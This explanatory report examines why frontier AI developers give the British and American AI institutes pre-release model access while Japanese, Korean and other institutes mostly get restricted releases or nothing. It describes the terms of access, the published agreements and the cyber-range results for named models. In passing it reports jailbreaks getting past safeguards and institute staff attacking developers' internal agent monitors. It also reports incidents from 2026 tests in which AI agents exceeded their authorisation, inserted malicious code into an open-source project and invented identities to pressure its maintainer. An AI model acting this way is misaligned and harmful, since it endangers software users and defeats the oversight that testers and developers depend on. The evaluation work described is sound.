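# Why frontier AI developers give some national AI institutes pre-release access and not others

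## What national AI institutes are and what pre-release access means

A national AI institute is a government or government-sponsored body that tests and studies advanced AI models. The most important models for its work come from frontier developers, the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose systems. Britain set up the first institute in November 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes it as the template for later ones in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. Developers regularly give the American and British institutes pre-release access, which lets them work with new models before any customer can. Most other institutes rarely or never get this access, and people who follow the subject disagree about why.

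Much of the testing is adversarial: staff try to get a model to do what its developer least wants it to do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute has got AI systems to share instructions for chemical and biological weapons and to plan and carry out cyberattacks, and that it found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Developers run tests like these themselves. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding paper of the British body, gave two reasons for a public tester anyway. Developers' own safety research follows no common standard, and some national security questions need knowledge that only governments hold. (To judge whether a model's answer about a nerve agent would really help anyone, it is useful to know things that states keep secret.)

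### Kinds of institute

The British body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), is a research organisation inside government and does not license models. According to its official page, its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It is well funded for a body of this sort, reporting a budget of £66 million a year. It also reports more than 100 technical staff, some of whom held senior posts at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In July 2026 the government broke up the ministry that housed the institute and moved the institute into the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

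The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Its formal name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change presumably follows from a presidential order of 29 September 2026 that, according to the Commerce Department, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The relevant agreements still use the name CAISI.

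CAISI does more than test models. Under the remit set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is industry's main point of contact in the US government. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, assesses foreign adversaries' models and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also represents American interests abroad against foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. Its distance from the White House is now in doubt because PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

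The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. It enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, and has legal powers over developers that UK AISI and CAISI lack. Some other governments have built on existing institutions. Singapore placed its institute at Nanyang Technological University, and South Korea placed its own in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded research agency. China has no single institute like UK AISI. Its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks.

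A developer with an unreleased model has reason to treat UK AISI and the EU AI Office differently. UK AISI would respond to a flaw by advising the company and perhaps publishing a research paper, whereas the AI Office could use the same flaw as evidence in an enforcement case.

### The terms of access

Access is a set of terms, and a developer can be generous on some and restrictive on others, though news reports tend to treat it as something an institute either has or lacks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found no common framework for describing these terms and proposed one in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. It separates access to the model, information about the model, and time. For government testers, where the model runs and who may publish also matter.

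Pre-release access varies in when it starts and how long it lasts. A tester may receive a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved partway through training, or a version close to the final one. Starting early gives the developer more time to fix what the tester finds. But a model can change a good deal in the last weeks before release, as Charnock and colleagues point out, so the findings may not apply to the released version.

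The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days of access as appropriate for most evaluations. Testers have often had far less. Outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both are 2025 models). In one to three weeks, according to the same researchers, testers can run their existing tools and find the obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat failed runs.

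Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help. Testing a model with its safeguards on shows how well they hold, while testing it with them reduced shows what the model could do for someone who got past them. NIST's May 2026 release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Such testing has risks. In late July 2026 UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents across 122 runs of its cyber tests, but identified no real-world harm. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* linked the risks to internet access, tools, credentials and reduced safeguards.

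Access also varies in how much of the model the tester can see. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester who can read the raw text has a better chance of telling a model that cannot do a task from one that is declining to do it or holding back. Reading this reasoning still counts as "black-box" access, in which the tester sends questions and reads the output. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and often the right to train the model further on the tester's own data. "White-box" access lets the tester see all of the model's internal workings.

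The probabilities help testers measure how often a model would give a rare answer. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). With access to the probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely that answer is without having to see it first. Developers may hesitate to share the probabilities because they can also help an outsider work out the model's size and design.

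Documents about a model can matter as much to a tester as access to the model itself. The useful ones cover the training data, the settings and tools the released product will have, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. How much developers share varies widely. A developer may give only a yes-or-no assurance, as OpenAI once did when it attested to METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. At most, a developer lets the tester read the full internal reports and the transcripts behind them.

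Developers and governments both have secrets to protect in choosing where the model runs. A developer would rather keep the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on its own servers and give testers remote access. A government has equally good reason not to type classified questions into a company's computers. CAISI's agreements support testing in classified settings, which partly addresses the government's concern.

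The last term of access covers publication. An institute may publish its own report or give its findings to the developer, which summarises them in the system card, the document a developer issues with a model to describe its abilities, risks and tests. Confidentiality agreements and redactions are common, partly because a leaked description of how to defeat a safeguard is dangerous. They also mean that the public may learn of a test only through the developer's account of it.

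A hypothetical example shows how much the terms of access affect what an institute can learn. Two institutes want to know whether an unreleased model can break into a water company's network, which takes ten steps in their simulation. The first has five days to test the model through the interface that ordinary customers will use. The model initially refuses. On the third day a tester finds a wording that gets round the refusal, which leaves time for three full attempts, and all three stall at step six. The institute can report that a tester got past the safeguards within three days, but it can't tell whether the attempts stalled because of the limit of the model's ability, a lingering effect of its safety training or bad luck.

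The second institute has five weeks, reduced safeguards and a view of the model's reasoning. Its first attempts also stall at step six, but the testers can see from the reasoning that the model is misreading the output of a scanning tool. They repair the tool in the second week and run 30 more attempts. Six reach the end, so the model can do the job about one time in five. At that rate, three attempts would all fail about half the time, so the first institute could easily have missed the ability even with a working tool. The second institute still does not know whether a member of the public could get this far, because its testers never faced the full safeguards. Both institutes can truthfully announce that they tested the model before release.

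### Pre-release access, restricted release and purchase

Pre-release access, in the strict sense, means that an outside tester can use a model before any customer has it. This is valuable because the developer can still fix, delay or drop the model.

In a restricted release, the developer supplies the model only to approved customers. A government agency among them gets the model before the general public, and newspapers may well call this early access. It differs from pre-release access because the developer has already judged the model fit to supply to some customers. The agency can use the model to search its own country's systems for security holes, for example, but it gets the model on a customer's terms. Those terms need not include reduced safeguards, internal documents or anyone at the company waiting for the agency's findings. The agency may still influence a later, wider release.

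After public release, anyone can buy access, including the institutes. Charnock and colleagues write that safeguards on the commercial product can hide what the model can do, and that query caps can leave testers with too few results for sound statistics. By then, the harm that a test might have prevented may also have happened.

Open-weight models are an exception to most of this, because anyone can download their parameters and test them without permission. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 this way after the Chinese company Z.ai released it openly in June 2026. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. An institute that no developer cooperates with can therefore still learn roughly what closed models could do on cyber tasks some months ago, though not what the next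 closed model will do.

Official language does not always distinguish these stages. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, defines pre-deployment evaluation as testing before release and post-deployment evaluation as testing of models already in use. A model in restricted release fits neither definition neatly, because some customers are using it but the public cannot. NIST's May announcement refers to evaluating models "before they are publicly available", which is broad enough to include models in restricted release. It also gives a total of more than 40 evaluations directly after mentioning both pre-deployment and post-deployment work, so the total may include tests done after release.

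### Voluntary agreements and the public record

Most access rests on voluntary agreements, under which the developer shares models and the institute accepts conditions on how it will handle them. No statute obliges the developer to sign or to continue. Paul Sandle reported in August 2026 that UK AISI receives models on this voluntary basis from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the institute as relying on these developers' goodwill. UK AISI has no legal power to compel them, so it could not require access when the White House asked developers in September 2026 to hold new models back from British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews.

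A company can be under pressure to sign a voluntary agreement. It may sign because it wants the tests, wants a government's business, or expects a law if it refuses. Such a law is possible in Britain, where the AI minister has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British policy.

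The texts of these agreements are mostly unpublished. The White House finalised a broader voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders have to piece the terms together from system cards, press releases, institutes' reports and leaks, as Charnock and colleagues largely did in their survey of current practice. A system card that names an institute is good evidence that some test took place, but it may leave out the number of days or the state of the safeguards. It is weaker evidence of no access when a card names no institute, because the parties may have agreed to keep the test private.

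## What the American and British institutes have received

Britain began testing unreleased models before the United States did. At an international AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models, but this was a political pledge that nobody could enforce. UK AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing. In May it confirmed that it had tested one model before deployment, but described the model only as "a frontier model".

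The results the institute published that month came from separate tests, run in April on models that the public could already use. Testers looked at cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action, and safeguards. They found that even basic jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safeguards) worked against every kind of built-in protection they examined. Any competent laboratory with an account could have run those tests. The institute therefore had access to unreleased models for some time before it published findings about a named unreleased model.

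In April 2024, the American and British governments agreed to test models jointly, exchange staff and research, and share access to models, as AISI announced. The agreement did not bind developers, which could still decide what to share with each institute. The American institute announced its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

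Within months, the institutes ran two joint tests, which they described as pre-deployment evaluations. They reported in November 2024 on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December on OpenAI's o1, an early example of a model that reasons at length before answering. At the end of 2024, the two institutes were in about the same position, since both had early access to new models from the same two companies and they published together.

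### The American agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which makes the Grok models, bringing the total to five developers with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said in the same release that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme for AI. Without the old and new texts, outsiders can't tell whether the renegotiation gave CAISI more access or mostly changed what it is supposed to look for.

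The terms that NIST did describe, including reduced safeguards and classified testing, are generous to the tester. Evaluators from other parts of the government may also take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security. A developer that gives CAISI, an office in the Commerce Department, access to a model may therefore be showing it to other agencies too.

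By that date, CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. This is good evidence that CAISI gets models early, but poor evidence about any particular developer, because NIST named none of the models. The evaluations could be spread evenly across the companies or come mostly from the two that signed in 2024. The three new agreements can't explain much of the total, since CAISI announced them on the day it gave the figure, though some of the new partners may have shared models earlier without a public agreement. NIST also didn't give the length of any test or describe a case in which a finding changed a release.

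NIST said the results should lead developers to improve their products voluntarily and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of "the state of international AI competition". That understanding would be useful to the government even if no test ever found a fault that a developer needed to fix.

### The British agreements

Microsoft signed agreements with both institutes at the same time. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the two together, as collaborative work to test its frontier models, assess safeguards and reduce risks to national security and public safety. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* gives a somewhat different account of the British agreement, under which the partners would develop methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. They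 would also study how conversational AI behaves with users in sensitive contexts, which is less closely related to national security.

UK AISI's agreement with Google DeepMind also centres on research. In December 2025 the institute announced a new research memorandum of understanding with the company, a signed statement of intent that governments use instead of a contract. Google DeepMind (2025) described its work with outside experts as one part of responsible development, alongside an internal council that reviews safety assessments. It named three private firms, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, among the partners that test its models, including Gemini 3.

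That memorandum came less than four months after a public dispute over the same company's testing. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes a letter in which the lawmakers complained that Google had delayed its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and refused to confirm whether government bodies such as UK AISI had tested the model. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that its models undergo rigorous checks during development, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception.

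The reply did not include the date of the British test. Google told *Time* magazine that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after releasing it on 25 March 2025. Both statements can be true, because the first release was a preview version and Google may have regarded testing after that date as part of development. But customers were already using the model, so this was not pre-release access. A company can have a long relationship with an institute and still give it a particular model only after release.

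The institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI has gone further into the companies' defences. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary collaborations in which its specialists look for weaknesses in the safeguards of leading models and help to strengthen them. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that in October 2025 the two companies reported work of this kind with both UK AISI and CAISI, and that UK AISI had referred to "deep system access" from developers.

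An institute that receives only a finished model can report that a jailbreak works, but if it also has access to the safeguards, it can help the developer find out why and then test the repaired version. Xander Davies, who works at the AI Security Institute, told The Star that his colleagues share a problem with the company, which tries to fix it and reports back. The institute has measured some improvement over time. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the newer of two models released six months apart. This figure compares only two models on selected requests, so it does not mean that safeguards in general became 40 times stronger.

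By July 2026 this work had extended to the companies' internal monitors, which watch AI agents for signs of misbehaviour. UK AISI reported that its staff were attacking frontier developers' monitors to see what got past them. Developers do not sell their internal monitors, so an institute cannot get this access by waiting for a model's public release.

### The British test of Claude Mythos Preview

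Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its cyberattack capabilities. The Star reported that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. UK AISI published findings six days after the announcement.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. The first was a set of "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025.

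A real attack chains together many skills, which a challenge of this kind tests one at a time. The institute therefore ran its second test on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an attacker has to work through from one machine to the next. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

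Mythos Preview took roughly 220 steps across ten attempts, and 96 of those came from three complete runs. The other seven runs must have averaged about 18 steps, not far above what Opus 4.6 managed. Most of the gain in the average therefore came from a few runs in which the model got past whatever stopped it in the rest. Those few runs matter most to a defender because an attacker can try again.

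The test also required a lot of computing. The institute allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so ten attempts on one range could use a billion. The model's performance was still improving near that limit, and the institute expected it to do better with more tokens. A tester with an ordinary customer's query cap would probably have stopped sooner and underestimated the model's abilities.

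Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates the control systems of industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the test did not show what it could do with the industrial part. Both ranges were easier than many real targets because they had no human defenders, little defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. It would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

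The institute's report omits when access began, how long the institute had the model, and the state of the safeguards. Six days would be a short time to set up and run the tests, read the transcripts and write up the results, though a team with the ranges already built might manage it by running attempts in parallel. An earlier start seems more likely, but the published record does not confirm this.

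The institute kept getting newer versions. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that in May it tested a later checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because no model had completed that range before. The earlier checkpoint had finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and the improvement to six could easily be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good, and succeeded nine times in 20 between them, the later one would do at least this much better nearly one time in five. Anthropic had already announced the model by then, but the institute was testing a newer version than the one announced.

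OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went through the same programme that spring and became the second model to finish one of the ranges. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to its account in May. The first rate means slightly less than threefold growth in a year, and the second nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above either trend, and the institute was unsure whether they marked a new, faster one. It uses these measurements to help the government prepare and passes them to bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses. A few months' notice of a new model is more useful to them when the doubling time is also only a few months.

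### The pause in British testing

The tests of late July 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions had consequences for the institute's programme. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that the agents were based on Anthropic and OpenAI models. They tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. This is a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts a component that other people's software depends on and so reaches all of that software at once.

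The institute had given the agents internet access on purpose, because a real attacker would have it. After the incident it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes the institute promised to make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. The institute announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluation work.

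Meanwhile, on 28 September, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. In October it published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a real supply-chain attack during the July tests. Neither company publicly ended its relationship with the institute as a result, though a company with doubts would have had little reason to announce them.

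The pause makes the British record for the autumn harder to interpret. If a model from those weeks has no British cyber evaluation, the cause could be the pause, the White House's September request to hold new models back from British testers (which it later reversed), or both.

Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported on 1 October that Google was supplying Gemini 4 Argon first to a select group of trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. According to Google, the model had already found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. This was a restricted release, though with unusually few guardrails, so a government agency that joined the programme would have been an approved user and not a pre-release tester.

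### What developers disclose about their testers

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses independent external testing separately for three kinds of misuse: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This breakdown is fuller than the one Google used in 2025, when lawmakers objected in a letter to the company that its "minimal" document on Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked any substantive detail about external evaluations.

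Later in 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a related complaint on his blog, thezvi, about the documents for Gemini 3. He objected that Google described external tests without naming the organisations that ran them, so readers could only hope that the testers were reputable and perhaps included the government institutes. He argued that a known tester can at least confirm the basic facts of the company's account and that nothing caused serious alarm, even if its own report takes longer. There may be good reasons to keep the details of a dangerous test private, but they apply much less to the tester's name.

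xAI has used a similar form of words. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) rests an important judgment, that the model's ability to carry out a whole cyberattack remained below that of a human professional, on "third-party testing". The phrase could cover a government institute, a private security firm or a university. Grok 4 also predates xAI's agreement with CAISI by about nine months, so it says little about what the American institute has received from the company since.

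Developers describe outside testing unevenly, so the institutes' own publications are often a better guide to who tested what. The table lists government bodies' tests of named models, including some done after release. It leaves out tests that nobody has tied to a particular model, which excludes nearly all of CAISI's tests.

| Model | Government tester | What the record gives about access |
|---|---|---|
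| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic, 2024) | British and American institutes, jointly | Before release |
| o1 (OpenAI, 2024) | British and American institutes, jointly | Before release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, 2025) | UK AISI | After the first release, by Google's account |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025) | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025) | UK AISI | A pre-release version, tested for behaviour against its developer's or users' intentions |
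| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | UK AISI | Cyber findings six days after the announcement; a newer checkpoint in May |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, 2026) | UK AISI | Cyber findings by early May 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | UK AISI | Findings from simulated attacks on 28 September 2026 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, 2026) | UK AISI and CAISI, jointly | Cyber findings in July 2026 |

The table lists only American and British institutes. For Mythos Preview, this reflects a real difference in access, since The Star reported that Britain was the only foreign government to receive the model. For the other models, it is weaker evidence that other countries' institutes lacked access, because some tests stay confidential.

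In 2024, the two leading institutes published together on new models from American companies. Their joint publication of July 2026 was instead a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which they found to trail the leading closed American models in cyber ability. UK AISI published its 2026 findings on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 under its own name. The American institute, CAISI, was almost certainly not far behind UK AISI in access that year, even though UK AISI had far more published tests of American models, because NIST did not name the models behind CAISI's total.

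## What the Japanese, Singaporean, South Korean and Canadian institutes have received

Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada all set up AI institutes in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since signed agreements with Japan's institute. OpenAI has also signed one with South Korea's institute, and Anthropic has signed one with the country's science ministry. As published, these agreements mostly cover testing methods, and none commits a developer to sharing a model before release. Developers did supply some of the most tightly restricted American models of 2026 to Japan's government and banks for defence against hackers, but this was restricted release rather than pre-release access.

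### Japan

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024. Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that works on cybersecurity and computing skills. A council led by the Cabinet Office oversees the institute. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025), 12 ministries and five other organisations take part.

Much of the Japan AI Safety Institute's work is for Japanese companies that use or sell AI. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes a guide to evaluating AI systems, a guide to red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) and a free tool that turns the guides into tests a company can run. About ten companies joined a task force to improve the tool. Staff also help draft international standards. None of this work requires access to unreleased models. The report, dated March 2026, lists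 in-house capability for evaluating AI as something still to develop, so the institute probably could not yet have run anything like the British cyber ranges by itself.

Japan's AI law, promulgated on 4 June 2025, obliges businesses to cooperate with the state's AI policies, which is more formal legal backing than UK AISI has. But the law sets no penalties, and slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute describe the state's role as giving businesses guidance, advice and information. If a developer declined to hand over an unreleased model, a ministry might raise the matter with it but could not fine it under this law.

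Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with the Japan AI Safety Institute on 29 October 2025. It announced the memorandum along with the opening of its Tokyo office, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on the same trip. The institute's notice of the signing, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), describes an agreement to exchange information and best practices on how companies evaluate the capabilities, limitations and risks of AI models. The two sides would also exchange views on where the technology is heading and support work on tools and benchmarks (standard tests) that apply across countries. The notice does not mention access to any model.

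The American institute's agreements with the same companies were broader. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes formal collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI on testing as well as research, and tests of new models from both companies followed within months. No public record shows the Japanese institute testing an unreleased Claude model since signing its own memorandum, though the parties may have kept a test private.

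Press coverage can make the agreements look more alike than they are. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) says Anthropic's memorandum with Australia, which includes joint safety and security evaluations, mirrors the company's arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. The Japanese notice does not support that comparison because it mentions no joint evaluations, though the full memorandum may go further.

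OpenAI's memorandum with the Japan AI Safety Institute, signed on 29 May 2026, commits the parties to even less. The memorandum "aims to explore opportunities for cooperation" on safety evaluation, benchmarking and cybersecurity, according to the institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026). The parties will exchange views on safety in particular industries, share what they know about evaluation methods and continue their discussions.

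On the same day, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that OpenAI would give its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to certain Japanese financial institutions, including banks, "in coordination with the U.S. government" (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026). She had just met OpenAI's chief strategy officer. She would not name the institutions but said they were already OpenAI customers. Asked how much this mattered compared with getting Mythos, she said that until then "we had not had access to frontier AI". She presumably meant the restricted cyber models, since anyone in Japan could already subscribe to the public ones.

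The banks received GPT-5.5-Cyber as customers, to protect their own systems, so this was restricted release.

Japan had been trying to get Mythos for longer. VOI's *Japan Seeks Access to Anthropic AI*, citing the Kyodo news agency, reported that the government was negotiating with Anthropic for the model to strengthen its cyber defences. Adnkronos' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026) reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Katayama on 12 May of plans to give the Japanese government and Japanese companies access within two weeks. Katayama was still waiting on 29 May. She said that two weeks sometimes turns into four, and mentioned an American executive order and Anthropic's relationship with the Department of War as possible complications.

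Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos on 2 June, three weeks after Bessent's promise and eight weeks after it announced the model. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries would get it, including the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions. The Japanese government did not disclose whether the country's companies outside finance, such as electricity and water suppliers, were included. Also in June, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Zawya.

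Google has made a similar offer, also to organisations with networks to defend. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* reports that Google Cloud will give Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and infrastructure operators early access to Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, a model with enhanced cybersecurity abilities.

It is unclear what part Japan's institute played in this. Project YATA-Shield, the country's plan for responding to the new cyber models, includes technical support by the institute, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's briefing *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*. In Adnkronos' *Japan’s Mythos Response “Must Involve Big Tech”*, the former digital minister Masaaki Taira said that the institute and the National Cybersecurity Office would "thoroughly support" the financial regulator. The institute's staff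 may therefore have worked with Mythos once the government had it. If so, they started at least seven weeks after UK AISI published its findings on the model.

Japanese officials relied on British tests in the meantime. Katayama argued that access to GPT-5.5 was worth having partly because UK AISI had recognised the model as exceeding a certain threshold. The Financial Services Agency (2026) also cited a report by the British institute when it advised banks in June on the threat from frontier AI. Japan can use published findings free of charge and without a developer's consent. But Britain chooses what to test, and Japan may learn little from the results about how well a model's safeguards work in Japanese.

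In June, Japan's government drafted a revision of its AI Basic Plan, which guides its AI policy, about six months after adopting the first version. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the draft calls for more cooperation with foreign government agencies and AI developers on risks such as misuse.

### Japan's request for vulnerability data

In autumn 2026 hackers broke into the systems of dozens of Japanese companies and government agencies. Eastmoney's *因风险不断上升 日本据悉希望美国科技公司共享未公开的软件漏洞*, a brief wire item of 5 November 2026, reported that Japan wanted American technology companies to share undisclosed software flaws. The headline of iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* specified American AI firms.

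The next day, the government announced an emergency package worth 10 billion yen (about $63 million). Under the package, the economy ministry would set up a team of experts who use AI to counter hackers and find weaknesses in networks. According to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026), the team is to cooperate with "advanced AI developers of friendly nations". This could include sharing undisclosed flaws, but there is no public record of an American company agreeing to share them.

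Vulnerability data describes flaws found in software. A typical record gives the program and version, the flaw's location in the code, how an attacker could exploit it and how serious it is. Whoever finds a flaw usually tells the program's maintainer in private and publishes the details after a fixed period, so that the maintainer has time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. Japan apparently wants to be told about flaws during that period.

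Access to a model would let Japan search for flaws itself, including in software that nobody at an American company has seen, such as a program written for one ministry. It would also let the institute measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Vulnerability data covers only the software the developer chose to examine. At most, it shows indirectly how capable the model is, because a model that has found 50 serious flaws in well-tested programs is evidently good at finding them. It doesn't show how easily a user could get the model to attack someone or give advice on chemical weapons.

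The data has some advantages for a government that mainly wants to protect its networks. The government can use it without an evaluation team or a large computing budget, and a hospital can act on it without knowing anything about AI.

Such notice soon loses its value as advance warning, however. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced on 16 November that the company was cutting its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for all others. Suppose Anthropic finds a critical flaw in a file-transfer program that Japanese hospitals use, and tells Japan on the same day as the maintainer. Japan would have 30 days, instead of up to 90 under the old window, to find and protect the affected hospitals before the details became public. It would have only nine days if the notice took three weeks to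 pass through two governments.

Sharing this data also carries a different risk from sharing a model. A developer that gives an institute remote access to a model can monitor how its staff use it and revoke that access, but it can't take back a description of an unrepaired flaw. Anyone who steals the description can use it at once, and each additional government that receives it increases the risk of a leak. The flaw is also usually in another company's product, and that product's maintainer may object to the AI developer telling a foreign government before a fix exists.

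### South Korea

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Its agreements with American developers came later than Japan's but go into more detail about the Korean language and society.

South Korea's science ministry signed a general memorandum on AI with OpenAI in October 2025. In 2026 the country joined GTAC, an OpenAI security programme for governments. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC* reports that the ministry also asked OpenAI to work directly with the country's AI institute on safety assessments and joint research, and that OpenAI agreed to consider this.

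OpenAI and South Korea's AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum in June 2026. They will share knowledge and best practices on evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk uses of AI, according to MLex's summary of the ministry's 16 June statement (*South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety*, 2026). Digital Today describes the memorandum as an extension of the 2025 one into safety. The Korea Times (2026) reports that the parties will also exchange technical information to develop an assessment framework that reflects the Korean language and the country's social context. This information might include unpublished details of how OpenAI tests its models, which would be useful to an evaluator, but these accounts do not mention access to unreleased models.

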